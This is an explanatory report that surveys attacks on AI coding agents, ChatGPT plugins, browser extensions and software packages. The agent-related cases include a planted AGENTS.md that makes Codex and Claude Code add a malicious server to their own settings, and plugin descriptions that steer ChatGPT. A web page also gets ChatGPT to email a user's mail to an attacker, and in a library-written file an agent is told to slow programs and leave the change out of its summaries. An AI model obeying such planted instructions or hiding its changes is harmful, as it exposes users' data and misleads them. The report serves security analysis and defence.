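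Claude Code made the change in about half of the tests. It normally asks for approval first and often refuses changes that look wrong, and the researchers found it much harder to fool than Codex. The two rates don't measure this difference, though, because the files and their instructions were different.

After the change, the researchers' server could also answer in place of the model and send Claude Code commands to run. Press reports disagree about how often this worked. Cornelißen reported a success rate of one half only for the setting change, while *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code*, by the vpnlab.io editorial team, also reported it for running commands. Both gave a rate of about a fifth for commands run within the original session.

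### Is there anything to patch?

In *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), the anoni.net community reported finding no public response from OpenAI or Anthropic by 2 November 2026. Both companies already advised people to start agents in a project's own folder. npm had removed the package.

Weizman and Samet wrote that there was "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch". They argued that an agent obeying an instruction file is working as intended, just like a browser displaying a phishing page. But browsers do warn people about known phishing pages, which makes the comparison a weaker defence of the companies than it sounds. An agent could similarly refuse to take instructions from the Downloads folder, or require a person to confirm any change to its own settings. Both measures would make this attack harder, though neither would be a bug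 fix in the usual sense.

OpenAI had fixed a related problem the year before. Check Point Research found that Codex would start MCP servers listed in a project's settings without asking the user, so opening a copy of someone else's project could run an attacker's command. Because Codex checked only that an entry was present, not what it contained, an attacker could also replace a harmless command with a malicious one after approval. According to Techzine's *OpenAI Codex CLI contained dangerous MCP security gap*, OpenAI closed the gap in version 0.23.0. In that attack, Codex ran the command directly, so the attacker did not have to manipulate the model. The planted file of 2026 got the model to write the entry into the user's own settings, where trusting an entry is normally reasonable.

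Companies have been less willing to change how agents trust folders. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security company Mindgard, describes how a user who approves a folder once in Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI also approves every later change to the files in it. Mindgard reported this behaviour to three vendors in February 2026, and all three closed the reports. The policy makes some sense for a project folder, where files change constantly and approving each change would soon become a nuisance, but much less for a folder that websites can write to.

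The anoni.net community classed the planted file as indirect prompt injection, and it fits the definition, since the agent read hostile instructions in the course of its work. The agent in Invariant Labs' demonstration went wrong by obeying a GitHub issue, which it should have treated as information. But an `AGENTS.md`, like a tool description, is meant to be followed, so a defence that separates instructions from data could easily accept the planted file as legitimate instructions.

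### What remains after the session

The text of an issue affects an agent when the agent reads it. It stays in the context for the rest of that session, and the next session normally starts without it. The issue remains on GitHub, where it can affect the next agent that goes through the issue list, but an agent that never reads it again is safe from it.

The planted file had more lasting effects because the agent turned its instructions into other things:

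| What the attack leaves behind | When it acts | How to end it |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile issue | When an agent reads it | Delete the issue |
| An instruction file | In each session that loads the file | Delete the file |
| A malicious server in Codex's settings | In every later Codex session, whatever the project | Remove the entry by hand |
| An installed malicious package | Whenever its code runs, with or without an agent | Treat the whole computer as compromised |
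| A stolen login token | Whenever the attacker uses it | Replace the token |

The jump from the second row to the third matters most to users. An instruction file affects only certain folders, though not always just its own. Cornelißen pointed out that Claude Code also looks for `AGENTS.md` in the folders above the one where it starts, so a file in Downloads can influence work in its subfolders. But Codex's settings apply to the entire computer. After a single session in Downloads, Codex would run the attacker's command each time it started, even in projects that had never contained hostile text.

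Deleting the file at that point doesn't help, as the vpnlab.io team warned, because the changed settings stay. The user has little reason to look for them, since the hostile text may be long gone from the context and the agent may be working on something unrelated. In the Claude Code attack, the changed setting applied only to one project, but the stolen token would have worked from any computer.

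The sequence can also run from software to text. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from April 2026, described a compromised software library that checks whether it is running under Codex and, if so, writes its own `AGENTS.md`. In NVIDIA's test, the file contained instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to the user's programs and leave the change out of its summaries. The library can presumably write the file again, so the instructions may return if the user deletes them but keeps the library.

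## ChatGPT plugins, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023, 20 months before Anthropic released MCP. A plugin connected the chatbot to an outside service, such as a flight search or a to-do list, and its developer described the service to the model in ordinary English. A dishonest developer could therefore have poisoned that description two years before Invariant Labs poisoned the description of an addition tool. Researchers studied this risk at the time and also tested how a hostile web page could misuse ChatGPT's plugins.

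### One description for people, another for the model

Every plugin had a manifest, a short file that its developer kept on their own web server. *Security study based on the Chatgpt plugin system* (Ren, 2024) reproduces a sample manifest from OpenAI's documentation. The sample has two names, `name_for_human` and `name_for_model`, and two descriptions, `description_for_human` and `description_for_model`. Other fields cover logins, a contact address and legal terms. The manifest also links to a second file, the API specification, which lists the requests that the plugin accepts and describes the data to send with each.

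People browsing the plugin store saw the description written for humans. Once a user enabled the plugin, ChatGPT loaded the description written for the model into the context, along with a list of the requests ChatGPT could make to the plugin. A developers' forum thread, *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from*, quotes OpenAI's documentation, which describes this text as "invisible to end users". The model's description could be up to 8,000 characters long, enough for well over a thousand words of instructions.

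An MCP tool has nearly the same parts as a ChatGPT plugin. Its description corresponds to `description_for_model`, and its input schema to the API specification. OpenAI now tells developers that MCP tools "act as the manual for ChatGPT to use your app", which is also how the plugin manifest worked. Like remote MCP servers, plugins ran on their developers' servers.

The main difference is that an MCP tool has a single description, and each application decides how much of it to show. In the plugin system the split was official, so a developer could write one thing for users and something else for the model without breaking the format. (Microsoft has kept the two descriptions in the manifest for its own Copilot plugins.)

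A mismatch between a plugin's description for users and its description for the model could cause problems even when nobody meant any harm. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) gives the example of Tira, a shopping plugin. The description for users made clear that Tira sold beauty products, but the description for the model left this out, and ChatGPT sent it requests for groceries.

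### What 268 plugins could do

Iqbal and colleagues compiled a taxonomy of the attacks that users, plugins and ChatGPT could carry out against each other. They started with attacks that earlier researchers had found on websites, phones and smart-home devices, and kept those that a party in the plugin system could attempt. They then identified new attacks by considering what each party could do to the others, and grouped the results by the attacker's goal.

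The researchers checked their taxonomy of attacks against real plugins. On 6 June 2023 they downloaded the manifests of the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store, and they added a few more plugins later. They read the manifests and API specifications by hand. When a plugin looked capable of one of the attacks, they installed it in ChatGPT and tested it. They revised the taxonomy when they found that an attack was impossible or discovered a new one.

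The description of AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product listings, included an instruction to always reply in English. ChatGPT normally replies in the user's language. With AMZPRO enabled, ChatGPT answered an Urdu request in English without ever calling the plugin, and it kept replying in English for the rest of the session.

Expedia's description contained an instruction to use its plugin for any travel question, with the words "always" and "any" in capitals. The researchers enabled it together with plugins from two competitors, Trip.com and Klook, and asked about travel. ChatGPT used Expedia's plugin without asking which they preferred. This comes close to tool shadowing, since one plugin's description seems to have affected whether ChatGPT used the others. But the researchers reported no test with the instruction removed, and ChatGPT might have chosen such a well-known company anyway.

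In another test, the researchers enabled Tira's plugin and one called Jio, from an outside company that also sold Tira's products. They asked specifically to shop from Tira, but ChatGPT sent the request to Jio.

Iqbal and colleagues counted six plugins that could take over a session, 12 that could intercept requests meant for another plugin or service, and 14 that could capture all requests on a topic. They saw ChatGPT answer in the wrong language and call the wrong plugin, but they didn't see anyone use this to steal data. They warned that the causes might be bugs, careless practice or a poorly designed interface. AMZPRO's author presumably just wanted listings in English, but tool poisoning relies on the same mechanism.

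The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, which replied that the issues were not a security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that the issues also put users and other plugins at risk. At least one plugin's developer had also reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI had not fixed it.

### A web page that read email

A plugin with an accurate description could still harm its user if a stranger's text reached the model. Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in May 2023 with two legitimate plugins. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called it the first working example he had seen of an attack that stole private data through ChatGPT plugins.

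*ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes the attack. The user had enabled WebPilot, which fetches web pages, and Zapier, which connects to email and many other services, and had given Zapier access to their mail. The user then asked ChatGPT to visit a page where Rehberger had placed instructions, and ChatGPT followed them. It used Zapier to fetch the latest email, summarised it, and used WebPilot to send the summary to a server the attacker controlled. The post says the flaw was "found in the wild", meaning in live products. The attack itself was Rehberger's own test.

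Rehberger named this cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which a web page makes the visitor's browser send a command to another site or device, such as the home router, with the visitor's authority. Both attacks exploit a confused deputy, which is the browser in the older attack and ChatGPT in Rehberger's.

Zapier responded quickly by requiring users to authenticate themselves when confirming an action. Rehberger noted that a plain confirmation link in the chat would have been useless because an attacker could instruct ChatGPT to open it. Zapier's fix is more reliable than a filter because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. However, it protected only Zapier's plugin, and every other developer had to build something similar.

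OpenAI adopted a rule to reject plugins that acted without the user's confirmation, but Rehberger doubted that it was enforcing the rule. For Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, he downloaded the metadata of all 445 approved plugins and identified 51 worth checking because they used OAuth, a standard way for people to let one service act on their account with another without sharing a password. Such plugins are likely to have access to private data. He tested a small sample and found several more that a web page could hijack, but the total number of vulnerable plugins is unknown.

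One plugin he tested, Chat with Code, gave ChatGPT access to the user's GitHub account. Instructions on a web page could make ChatGPT use the plugin to steal private code or make all the user's private repositories public. Invariant Labs' 2025 attack on GitHub's MCP server exposed private repositories in much the same way, but the instructions were in a GitHub issue instead of on a web page.

Rehberger had contacted OpenAI about these problems at least four times, with little or no response. An accident apparently led OpenAI to finally remove Chat with Code. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, a Reddit user complained that ChatGPT had posted an issue on GitHub without being told to. The complaint drew attention on Hacker News, and within hours OpenAI removed the plugin because it did not ask users for confirmation.

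OpenAI's documentation required a confirmation step for requests that might change the user's data, but this rule did not cover requests that only read data. Rehberger pointed out that cross-plugin request forgery also works on read-only requests, unlike cross-site request forgery in browsers, because ChatGPT can pass on what it has read. In his attack, fetching an email exposed the user's private data.

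### Flaws in the login process

Salt Labs, the research arm of Salt Security, reported a different set of problems in March 2024. They concerned how users linked their accounts to plugins, and an attacker could exploit any of them without getting a model to follow hostile text.

One flaw was in ChatGPT itself. When a user installed a plugin, ChatGPT sent them to the plugin's website to approve it, received a code and used the code to complete the installation. Salt Security (2024) explained that an attacker could obtain a code for a malicious plugin and put it in a link. SecurityWeek reported that clicking the link would have installed the plugin without the user's confirmation, and that the plugin could then have received whatever the user typed.

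Another flaw was in PluginLab, a toolkit for building plugins. PluginLab didn't properly check who was requesting a login code, so an attacker could supply another user's ID and receive a code that gave access to that user's account. One affected plugin, AskTheCode, connected to GitHub, so the attacker could have reached the victim's repositories without the victim clicking anything.

Salt Labs also found several plugins that didn't check the web address where the login process sent its code. A doctored link could send the code to the attacker instead. The researchers demonstrated this on a plugin called Charts by Kesem AI.

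These are ordinary web vulnerabilities, and a programmer can fix them completely by adding the missing checks. Salt Labs reported them to OpenAI in July 2023 and to the plugin developers in September, according to SC Magazine. All had been fixed by publication, and Salt Security found no evidence that anyone had exploited them. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in ChatGPT Plugins Exposed User Data and Accounts* (2024) lists the case as an AI incident but notes that nobody had reported actual harm.

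The installation flaw is most closely related to tool poisoning, because it could have put a malicious plugin's description into the context without the user's approval.

The plugin cases involve three attackers, who start with different powers and call for different remedies:

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Does the model have to obey hostile text? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plugin's author | The description, the server and any data that users send to it | Only to affect the rest of the conversation | Review of plugins, and limits on what each one receives |
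| The author of a web page | Some text that ChatGPT reads | Yes | Confirmation outside the model's control |
| An outsider exploiting a login flaw | A doctored link or a false request | No | A correction to the login code |

### Did anyone publish a trojaned plugin?

There seems to be no documented case of a ChatGPT plugin that its author built to betray users. The closest candidate in Iqbal and colleagues' study is a duplicate of Upskillr. The store listed two plugins with that name and the same code, one hosted by upskillr.ai and the other by an unrelated review site. The second could have been an impostor, but its server didn't respond when the researchers tried it, and they couldn't establish its purpose.

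Other plugins had plausible reasons to collect data that a thief would want. ChatSSHPlug asked users for passwords or private keys so that it could manage their servers. PDF Exporter received conversations to turn into documents, and in the researchers' test these included login details. A trojan could have appeared to behave the same way, because the theft would have taken place on the developer's server, where neither the user nor OpenAI could see it.

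The lack of a documented case is therefore only weak evidence that none existed. The plugin system also lasted only about a year and stayed fairly small, so criminals may have had better targets. Ren collected 1,033 plugins, far fewer than the tens of thousands of extensions available for Chrome or Firefox.

Rehberger built a deliberately malicious GPT as a demonstration. OpenAI launched GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT, in November 2023, and they soon replaced plugins. Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents* describes how Rehberger's GPT offered a game of tic-tac-toe, asked the player for an email address and password, and sent them to an outside server. OpenAI had an automatic check to stop people publishing malicious GPTs, but Rehberger showed how an attacker might get past it, as SecurityWeek reported.

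### What replaced plugins, and how OpenAI reviews it

OpenAI blocked new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and ended the existing ones on 9 April. The block came six days after Salt Labs' announcement, but OpenAI's stated reason was that GPTs could now do everything plugins did, according to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*. GPTs could connect to outside services through "actions", which were structured much like plugins.

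OpenAI then adopted MCP, built a system of apps on it, and began accepting apps for review in December 2025 (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). In July 2026 it replaced the app directory with a plugin directory (Timms, *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins*, 2026). Timms's company sells one of the products listed there. These new plugins can contain an MCP server, written instructions called skills, or both.

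The rules have become much more specific. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* ban tool descriptions and other metadata that seek secrets, direct unauthorised transfers of data, override safeguards or conceal what a tool does. These bans cover Invariant Labs' addition tool fairly completely. The guidelines also ban text that influences how the model chooses or uses other plugins, which would rule out both Expedia's instruction and tool shadowing. Plugins may not collect passwords or access keys, as ChatSSHPlug did, or request a full conversation history. AMZPRO's instruction is harder to classify because the guidelines don't address the language of replies.

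Rules of this kind had little effect in 2023, when one person reportedly reviewed all the plugins. Iqbal and colleagues found several plugins in the store that broke OpenAI's policies, including one called AI Agents that put instructions for ChatGPT in its responses. Developers must now verify their identity before they can publish, and OpenAI has automated part of the review.

OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* describes the process for MCP servers. When a developer submits a plugin, OpenAI stores and reviews a copy of its tool descriptions and input schemas. After publication, it periodically fetches the current versions from the developer's server and compares them with the stored copy. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks. If a description has changed, ChatGPT keeps using the old one until the new one passes.

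This is a form of pinning in which OpenAI approves changes on the user's behalf. It would have delayed, and perhaps stopped, the rug pull in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp experiment. However, the protection depends on how accurate the checks are, and OpenAI's documentation gives no error rates for them. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner missed more than half of their attack scenarios.

The stored copy also doesn't include the server's code. OpenAI tells developers that changes to the server take effect before a scan can discover or approve them, and that changes to a tool's results need no new submission if the tool's published definition is still accurate. A developer could pass review with an accurate description and harmless code, then change the code to keep a copy of everything users send or to return hostile instructions in a tool's results. OpenAI can still investigate and remove the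 plugin if users report it, but users would see little sign of theft on a remote server.

Iqbal and colleagues recommended in 2023 that platforms host the plugins' code themselves, so that they could review each update before it reached users. Browser extension stores already work more like this, since developers upload an extension's complete code to the store.

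## A hijacked browser extension: Cyberhaven, December 2024

Google checks the code of extensions and their updates before offering them in the Chrome Web Store. In December 2024 an attacker got a malicious update to the security company Cyberhaven's extension through those checks. Cyberhaven sells software that stops employees from leaking business data. Its Chrome extension can block attempts to copy files from an important database into an insecure online tool, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024).

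### How the attacker got permission to publish

The attack began on 24 December with an email to the extension's public support address. According to DomainTools' independent technical analysis, *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025), the email claimed that Google might remove the extension for breaking the store's policies. A link led to a genuine Google page where users decide whether an outside application may use their account. The attacker's application was called "Privacy Policy Extension". *Trojanized Chrome Extensions*, by the security researcher dmpdump, notes that it requested permission to see, update and publish extensions in the store. A Cyberhaven employee approved the request.

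According to Cyberhaven (2024), the employee's account had multi-factor authentication and Google's Advanced Protection, but Google showed no extra prompt. The application used OAuth, so the attacker never needed a password. The company's chief executive described the employee's credentials as compromised, but its technical write-up says they were not, which fits the method better.

The attacker then copied a clean version of the extension, added malicious code and uploaded the result as version 24.10.4. It passed the store's security review and replaced the official version.

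### Twenty-five hours

Ting (2024) wrote in *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* that the malicious code was active from 1:32 a.m. UTC on 25 December to 2:50 a.m. on 26 December. Browsers that updated automatically during those 25 hours installed it. Cyberhaven discovered the code after about 22 hours and removed the malicious version from the store within another hour. The code stayed active for roughly two more hours, presumably because browsers kept it until their next update.

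Once installed, the code contacted the attacker's server and downloaded settings that named a target website. On the computers Cyberhaven examined, the target was Facebook. When a logged-in user visited the site, the code collected their access token, details of their personal, business and advertising accounts, and their cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in. It also looked for QR codes whenever the user clicked on a Facebook page. Cyberhaven believes this was meant to get past extra login checks.

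Ting's early statement also mentioned AI platforms as targets. The company later found settings for ChatGPT on a few machines, but reported that the code couldn't send data while using them. Cyberhaven's *Additional data recently discovered via telemetry gathered by our 24.10.6 extension* (2025) put the share at .0002% of affected machines. That figure is probably a mistake, because .0002% of 400,000 machines is less than one.

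The figure of 400,000 comes from the store's listing and is often mistaken for a count of victims:

| Figure | What it measures | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| 25 hours | Time the malicious code was active | Confirmed by Cyberhaven |
| 400,000 | Users of the extension according to the store | A rough ceiling on exposure |
| Browsers that installed version 24.10.4 | Actual exposure | Cyberhaven's public posts give no number |
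| Users whose Facebook data reached the attacker | Actual theft | Cyberhaven's public posts give no number |

The true exposure may have been well below this maximum. The store counts browsers that have checked for updates in the past seven days, but many work computers were presumably off on Christmas Day. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) reports that user numbers across the whole store fall sharply at that time of year.

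### The wider campaign

DomainTools found 18 web domains that had pointed to the attacker's server since early November. Many domains in the wider network had names resembling those of AI tools, VPNs and ad blockers. DomainTools concluded with high confidence that the incident was part of a months-long campaign, and thought the attacker was more likely a criminal than a government.

John Tuckner, founder of the security company Secure Annex, linked at least 29 extensions to the campaign, 16 of them compromised in December 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Cyberhaven Chrome Extension Hack Linked to Widening Supply Chain Campaign*. Booz Allen Hamilton, which Cyberhaven hired to investigate, counted more than 30 others as "potentially compromised". They had a combined user base of over 2.6 million, according to Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025).

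That total probably overstates the hijacking. Tuckner and Wladimir Palant, who founded Adblock Plus, found that some of the extensions' developers had added the data-gathering code themselves, using a software kit that let them make money from it. Cyberhaven's extension and others with similar code had about 1.5 million of the 2.6 million users. Most of the other extensions contained a web address that The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025) connects to BIScience, a data company alleged to supply such a kit. The loss of privacy may be similar for users, but better protection of developers' accounts would not stop a developer from selling the data.

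### Why the update needed no new approval

Every extension has a manifest, a file that lists the permissions the extension needs. *It's not Easy* (Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle et al., 2025) describes the main kinds. The "history" permission, for example, lets an extension read and change the user's browsing history. Host permissions specify the websites an extension can exchange data with. The manifest can also list content scripts, which are pieces of code that run inside web pages, and the addresses where they should run. A content script can read and alter a page, and a single manifest entry can apply it to every page the user visits.

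When a user installs an extension, Chrome warns them about its more powerful permissions. If an update needs more access than the user has accepted, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees. An update that stays within the existing permissions installs without a prompt, whatever its code does with them.

A product that monitors where employees put company data needs broad access to web pages. Booz Allen Hamilton found that the malicious code could potentially reach user data through the extension's permissions. Customers had already granted those permissions to a security product, so the attacker did not need to persuade them to grant access. Chrome could not detect that someone else was now using it.

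The same code can be dangerous or harmless depending on the extension's permissions. Hsu and colleagues found a malicious extension and a harmless one with identical code. The harmless one lacked two permissions, so the malicious part of the code could not work.

They also found that malicious extensions often list large numbers of Google addresses instead of requesting access to all websites. This may be because a request for all websites leads to a more thorough review. An attacker who takes over an established extension with broad access has less reason to avoid such a request, because it looks normal for that product.

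### How well can automated checks find malicious extensions?

Rosenzweig and colleagues tried to build a detector for malicious extensions in the Chrome Web Store. They collected 7,140 extensions that Google had removed as malware and 63,598 that they assumed were harmless, mostly because they had stayed in the store for almost a year. They trained three classifiers, programs that learn to sort items into categories. One used the extensions' code, another used information such as permissions, file sizes and reviews, and the third used both. In laboratory tests, each was right about 98% of the time.

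The researchers then ran the classifiers on 35,462 extensions published or updated in 2023. All three flagged the same 1,131 as malicious. Google had already removed 28 of these before the researchers began checking by hand. They examined 200 others and confirmed 40 as malicious, bringing the total to 68, with more than 13 million users between them. The other 160 were not confirmed as malicious, so a store that blocked every extension the classifiers flagged would have blocked many from honest developers.

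Malicious extensions also change over time. When retrained without any examples from 2023, the classifiers missed 54% to 79% of that year's malware, compared with 4% to 6% of the older malware. Commercial products did worse. VirusTotal combines more than 70 security scanners, which together flagged only 293 of the 7,140 known malicious extensions.

A hijacked extension would probably be even harder to detect for the classifier that relied on information about the extension. One of its most useful clues was the number of extensions from the same developer, which averaged 338 for malware developers and about three for honest ones. Cyberhaven's extension came from a real company, and most of its code was genuine.

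Human reviewers and Google's own systems miss a lot too. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno and Vallina-Rodriguez, 2024) found that 86% of rule-breaking extensions closely resembled ones the store had already vetted. In Hsu and colleagues' data, malware stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after its last update. Cyberhaven's 25 hours is very short by comparison, perhaps because the company had its own security team and good reason to notice an update it hadn't published. When the publisher is the one collecting the data, no one is watching the extension's updates in this way.

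### A privacy extension that copied AI conversations

Urban VPN Proxy was a free Chrome extension that promised private browsing. It had more than six million users, a 4.7-star rating and Google's "Featured" badge. Google says its staff review each extension that gets the badge. On 9 July 2025 the publisher released version 5.5.0, which started copying users' conversations with AI chatbots, according to the security company Koi. Existing users received the new version through automatic updates.

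The code ran inside the pages of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other chatbots. It intercepted the traffic between the page and the chatbot's servers, extracted the prompts and replies, and sent them to Urban VPN. This continued when the VPN was switched off, and the only way to stop it was to uninstall the extension. Koi found the same code in seven more listings from the publisher in the Chrome and Edge stores, for a total of over eight million users. (Anyone with two of the extensions counts twice.)

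The extension also offered "AI protection", which warned people who were about to share personal details with a chatbot. Turning off these warnings didn't stop the copying.

Unlike the Cyberhaven attacker, the publisher disclosed some of what it was doing. Its setup screen mentioned AI communication, and its privacy policy said it collected prompts and replies and disclosed prompts for "marketing analytics purposes". The policy also described sharing browsing data with BIScience, which owns the publisher, according to The Hacker News. But people who installed the extension before July 2025 never saw the new setup screen, and the store listing said the developer didn't sell data to third parties outside approved uses.

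Koi, which sells protection against such extensions, wrote that the publisher sold the conversations. Its technical evidence shows them going to Urban VPN's servers, but it bases the claim of a sale on the privacy policy. The collection is serious even without a sale, because people tell chatbots about their health, money and work.

The extensions appeared to be gone from the Chrome store in December 2025 but were still available for Edge, according to Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy*. In March 2026, a user in the forum thread *Security Report* wrote that Urban VPN was back in the Chrome store.

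Data-collecting code can also sit unused in an official release. In July 2026, Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, an extension with over 1.6 million installations, after a security company found hidden code that could collect browsing history. The code was inactive, and there was no evidence that any data had left users' computers, according to ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension After Hidden Code Found* (2026).

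### Code that needs no model to obey it

Urban VPN's code copied conversations with AI models in the browser, where the chatbot could not detect the copying or refuse to take part. The code did not have to influence a model, so a model's safety training, which made such a difference to tool poisoning, is irrelevant here.

The browser limits what an extension can reach. The attacker who hijacked Cyberhaven's extension could use only the access it already had, and a reviewer could in principle work out what that access allowed from the code and the manifest. A poisoned tool description comes with no list of permissions, and its reach depends on the agent's other tools, which its reviewer may know nothing about.

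In both kinds of attack, the user's approval of one version carries over to a later, malicious one. Chrome applied customers' earlier acceptance of Cyberhaven's extension to the attacker's version, just as Cursor applied a user's approval of a harmless fact-of-the-day tool to its rewritten description. A user could therefore have read everything carefully before approving it and still have been exposed later.

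Cyberhaven responded by restricting which applications its employees could authorise and alerting its security team whenever a new version of the extension appeared in the store. It also planned to host the extension itself, have its software on customers' computers check that the extension was intact, and let customers control when they received new versions. Delaying updates allows time for someone to discover a malicious one, but it also delays fixes. In December 2024, the clean version reached users through the same automatic updates as the malicious one.

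## Compromised software packages: XZ Utils and Mastra

XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression tools whose code many other Linux programs use. In 2024, one of its maintainers, who accept changes and publish releases, turned out to have added a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. The attacker had gained permission to publish by volunteering for the work, whereas the attacker who hijacked Cyberhaven's extension had tricked an employee.

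Two years later, a different attacker used a stolen account to add malware to more than a hundred packages of Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. Like the XZ Utils attack, this one did not require deceiving a model.

### How a volunteer became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009 as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project their first contribution, a small settings file for text editors. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) lists several more contributions from the following months that seem fine even in hindsight.

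In the spring of 2022, two people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens started complaining on the project's mailing list that changes took too long and that XZ needed a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited the work, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. The complainers' email addresses have never turned up anywhere else, even in leaked databases, so Cox thinks the identities were probably fakes created to push Collin into sharing control.

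By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and by March 2023 was publishing releases. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, went through 1,020 commits (recorded changes to the project's files) and 307 mailing list messages to find out what the attacker had done in all that time. Most of it was documentation and translation, which takes little expertise and attracts little scrutiny. Only eight commits contained malicious code, all of them from 2024. (They put the attacker's involvement at 2.6 years, although the first and last dates they give are only 29 months apart.)

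Przymus and Durieux acknowledge that this behaviour often looks the same as a keen, skilled and honest contributor's. A project that treated such contributors as suspects would mostly drive away people whose help it needs.

### A release that didn't match its source

Anyone can read the code in XZ's public repository. But Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora, which assemble thousands of programs into a complete operating system, built XZ from release archives rather than from the repository. A maintainer prepares an archive for each new version. It usually contains extra files that standard tools generate to make building easier, so some difference from the repository is normal.

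The attacker split the backdoor between the public repository and the release archives. Most of it was in the repository, disguised as sample files for testing. Compression projects keep many such files, some of them deliberately damaged, and reviewers can't read them like ordinary code. The attacker added the code that activated the backdoor to a build script, but only in the release archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. In *xz backdoor*, Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), called the files in the repository "harmless without the trigger code".

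The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program that usually accepts remote logins over SSH. The standard version doesn't use XZ, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify it to work with systemd, which starts and supervises a computer's services, and systemd used code from XZ. The backdoor therefore reached a program whose developers had never chosen to depend on XZ. Somebody with the attacker's private key could have run commands on an affected server without logging in, while everyone else's logins worked as usual.

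Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins had become slightly slower and were using a lot of processor time. In a test reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also saw errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. Freund, who is not a security researcher, at first suspected Debian's own package and then traced the problem to XZ.

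Users of Red Hat's distributions had seen the memory errors in early March. The attacker responded with a misleading fix and then with version 5.6.1, which changed the hidden code to avoid the errors. Freund privately alerted the distributions on 28 March 2024, 33 days after version 5.6.0 was released, and published the finding the next day. The backdoor was exposed by a side effect that a more careful programmer might have avoided.

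Most Linux users never received the affected versions because the stable editions of the large distributions adopt new software slowly. The attacker had tried to speed this up by writing to a Fedora developer and, on the day Freund raised the alarm, asking Ubuntu to adopt 5.6.1. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that the malicious release reached openSUSE Tumbleweed, a continuously updated distribution that some people use every day. Przymus and Durieux therefore slightly understate its spread when they write that it never got beyond the testing phase. Nobody is known to have used the backdoor.

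The distributions went back to older versions. GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and restored Collin's after five days. Collin then had to review almost three years of commits, and he published clean releases on 29 May.

### Mastra: one added line

The Mastra attack took less than a day from the first preparation to the last malicious release. Mastra's packages on npm mostly share the prefix `@mastra`, and some maintainers' accounts have the right to publish new versions of all of them. An attacker took over one of those accounts. Microsoft (2026) reconstructed what happened next:

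1. On 16 June 2026, at 07:05 UTC, the attacker used a second account to publish a new package, `easy-day-js`. It imitated `dayjs`, a library for handling dates that has about 57 million downloads a week. This first version, 1.11.21, contained a copy of the real library's code and nothing harmful.

2. At 01:01 the next morning, the attacker published version 1.11.22, which added a malicious installation script.

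3. Within about 20 minutes, the attacker started publishing new versions of Mastra's packages that listed `easy-day-js` as a dependency.

In the main `mastra` package, that line was the only change from the previous version. The public repository had no matching change, and *A Forgotten Contributor Account Compromised the Entire Mastra npm Package Scope* (Corneci, 2026) reports that none of Mastra's code used the new library. The line's only purpose was to make npm download the library.

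The line gave a version range, `^1.11.21`, and didn't name the malicious version. With the caret, npm accepts 1.11.21 or any later version below 2.0.0. By convention, a change in the first of the three numbers means an update may break programs that rely on the package, while changes in the other two should be safe. Developers use ranges to receive fixes without editing the line each time.

A fresh installation fetched 1.11.22, the newest version in the range. As Penligent's *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack, What easy-day-js Did and How to Respond* points out, a reviewer could have checked the version named in the line, found clean code and still missed the attack. A range can admit versions its publisher has not yet released, so approving one is a little like approving a tool whose description is stored on someone else's server. MCP servers on npm can change in the same way, and an update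 had made one of them, postmark-mcp, malicious the year before.

### Code that runs on installation

An installation script is a command that npm runs on the user's computer when it installs a package. Legitimate packages use these scripts for tasks such as preparing components for a particular type of computer. The script has the same privileges as the person or system installing the package. Installing the package was therefore enough to expose victims of the Mastra attack, even if they never built an agent, started an MCP server or ran any of Mastra's own code. This was also true of the automated systems that companies use to build and test software.

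The script in `easy-day-js` downloaded a second program, which accepted further commands from the attackers and restarted whenever the user logged in. Removing the package did not remove this program. On some Windows computers, Microsoft saw the attackers go on to install another backdoor and gain the highest level of access.

The second program also looked for 166 browser extensions that manage cryptocurrency. Corneci described it as a wallet stealer, but Penligent, drawing on analyses by two security companies, reports that the recovered code only listed the wallets it found, without copying their contents. The distinction may not matter much to a victim, because the attacker could send more code to copy the contents too. Corneci also warned that developers who use an agent framework are especially likely to have keys for paid AI models on their computers.

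### How the attacker got the account

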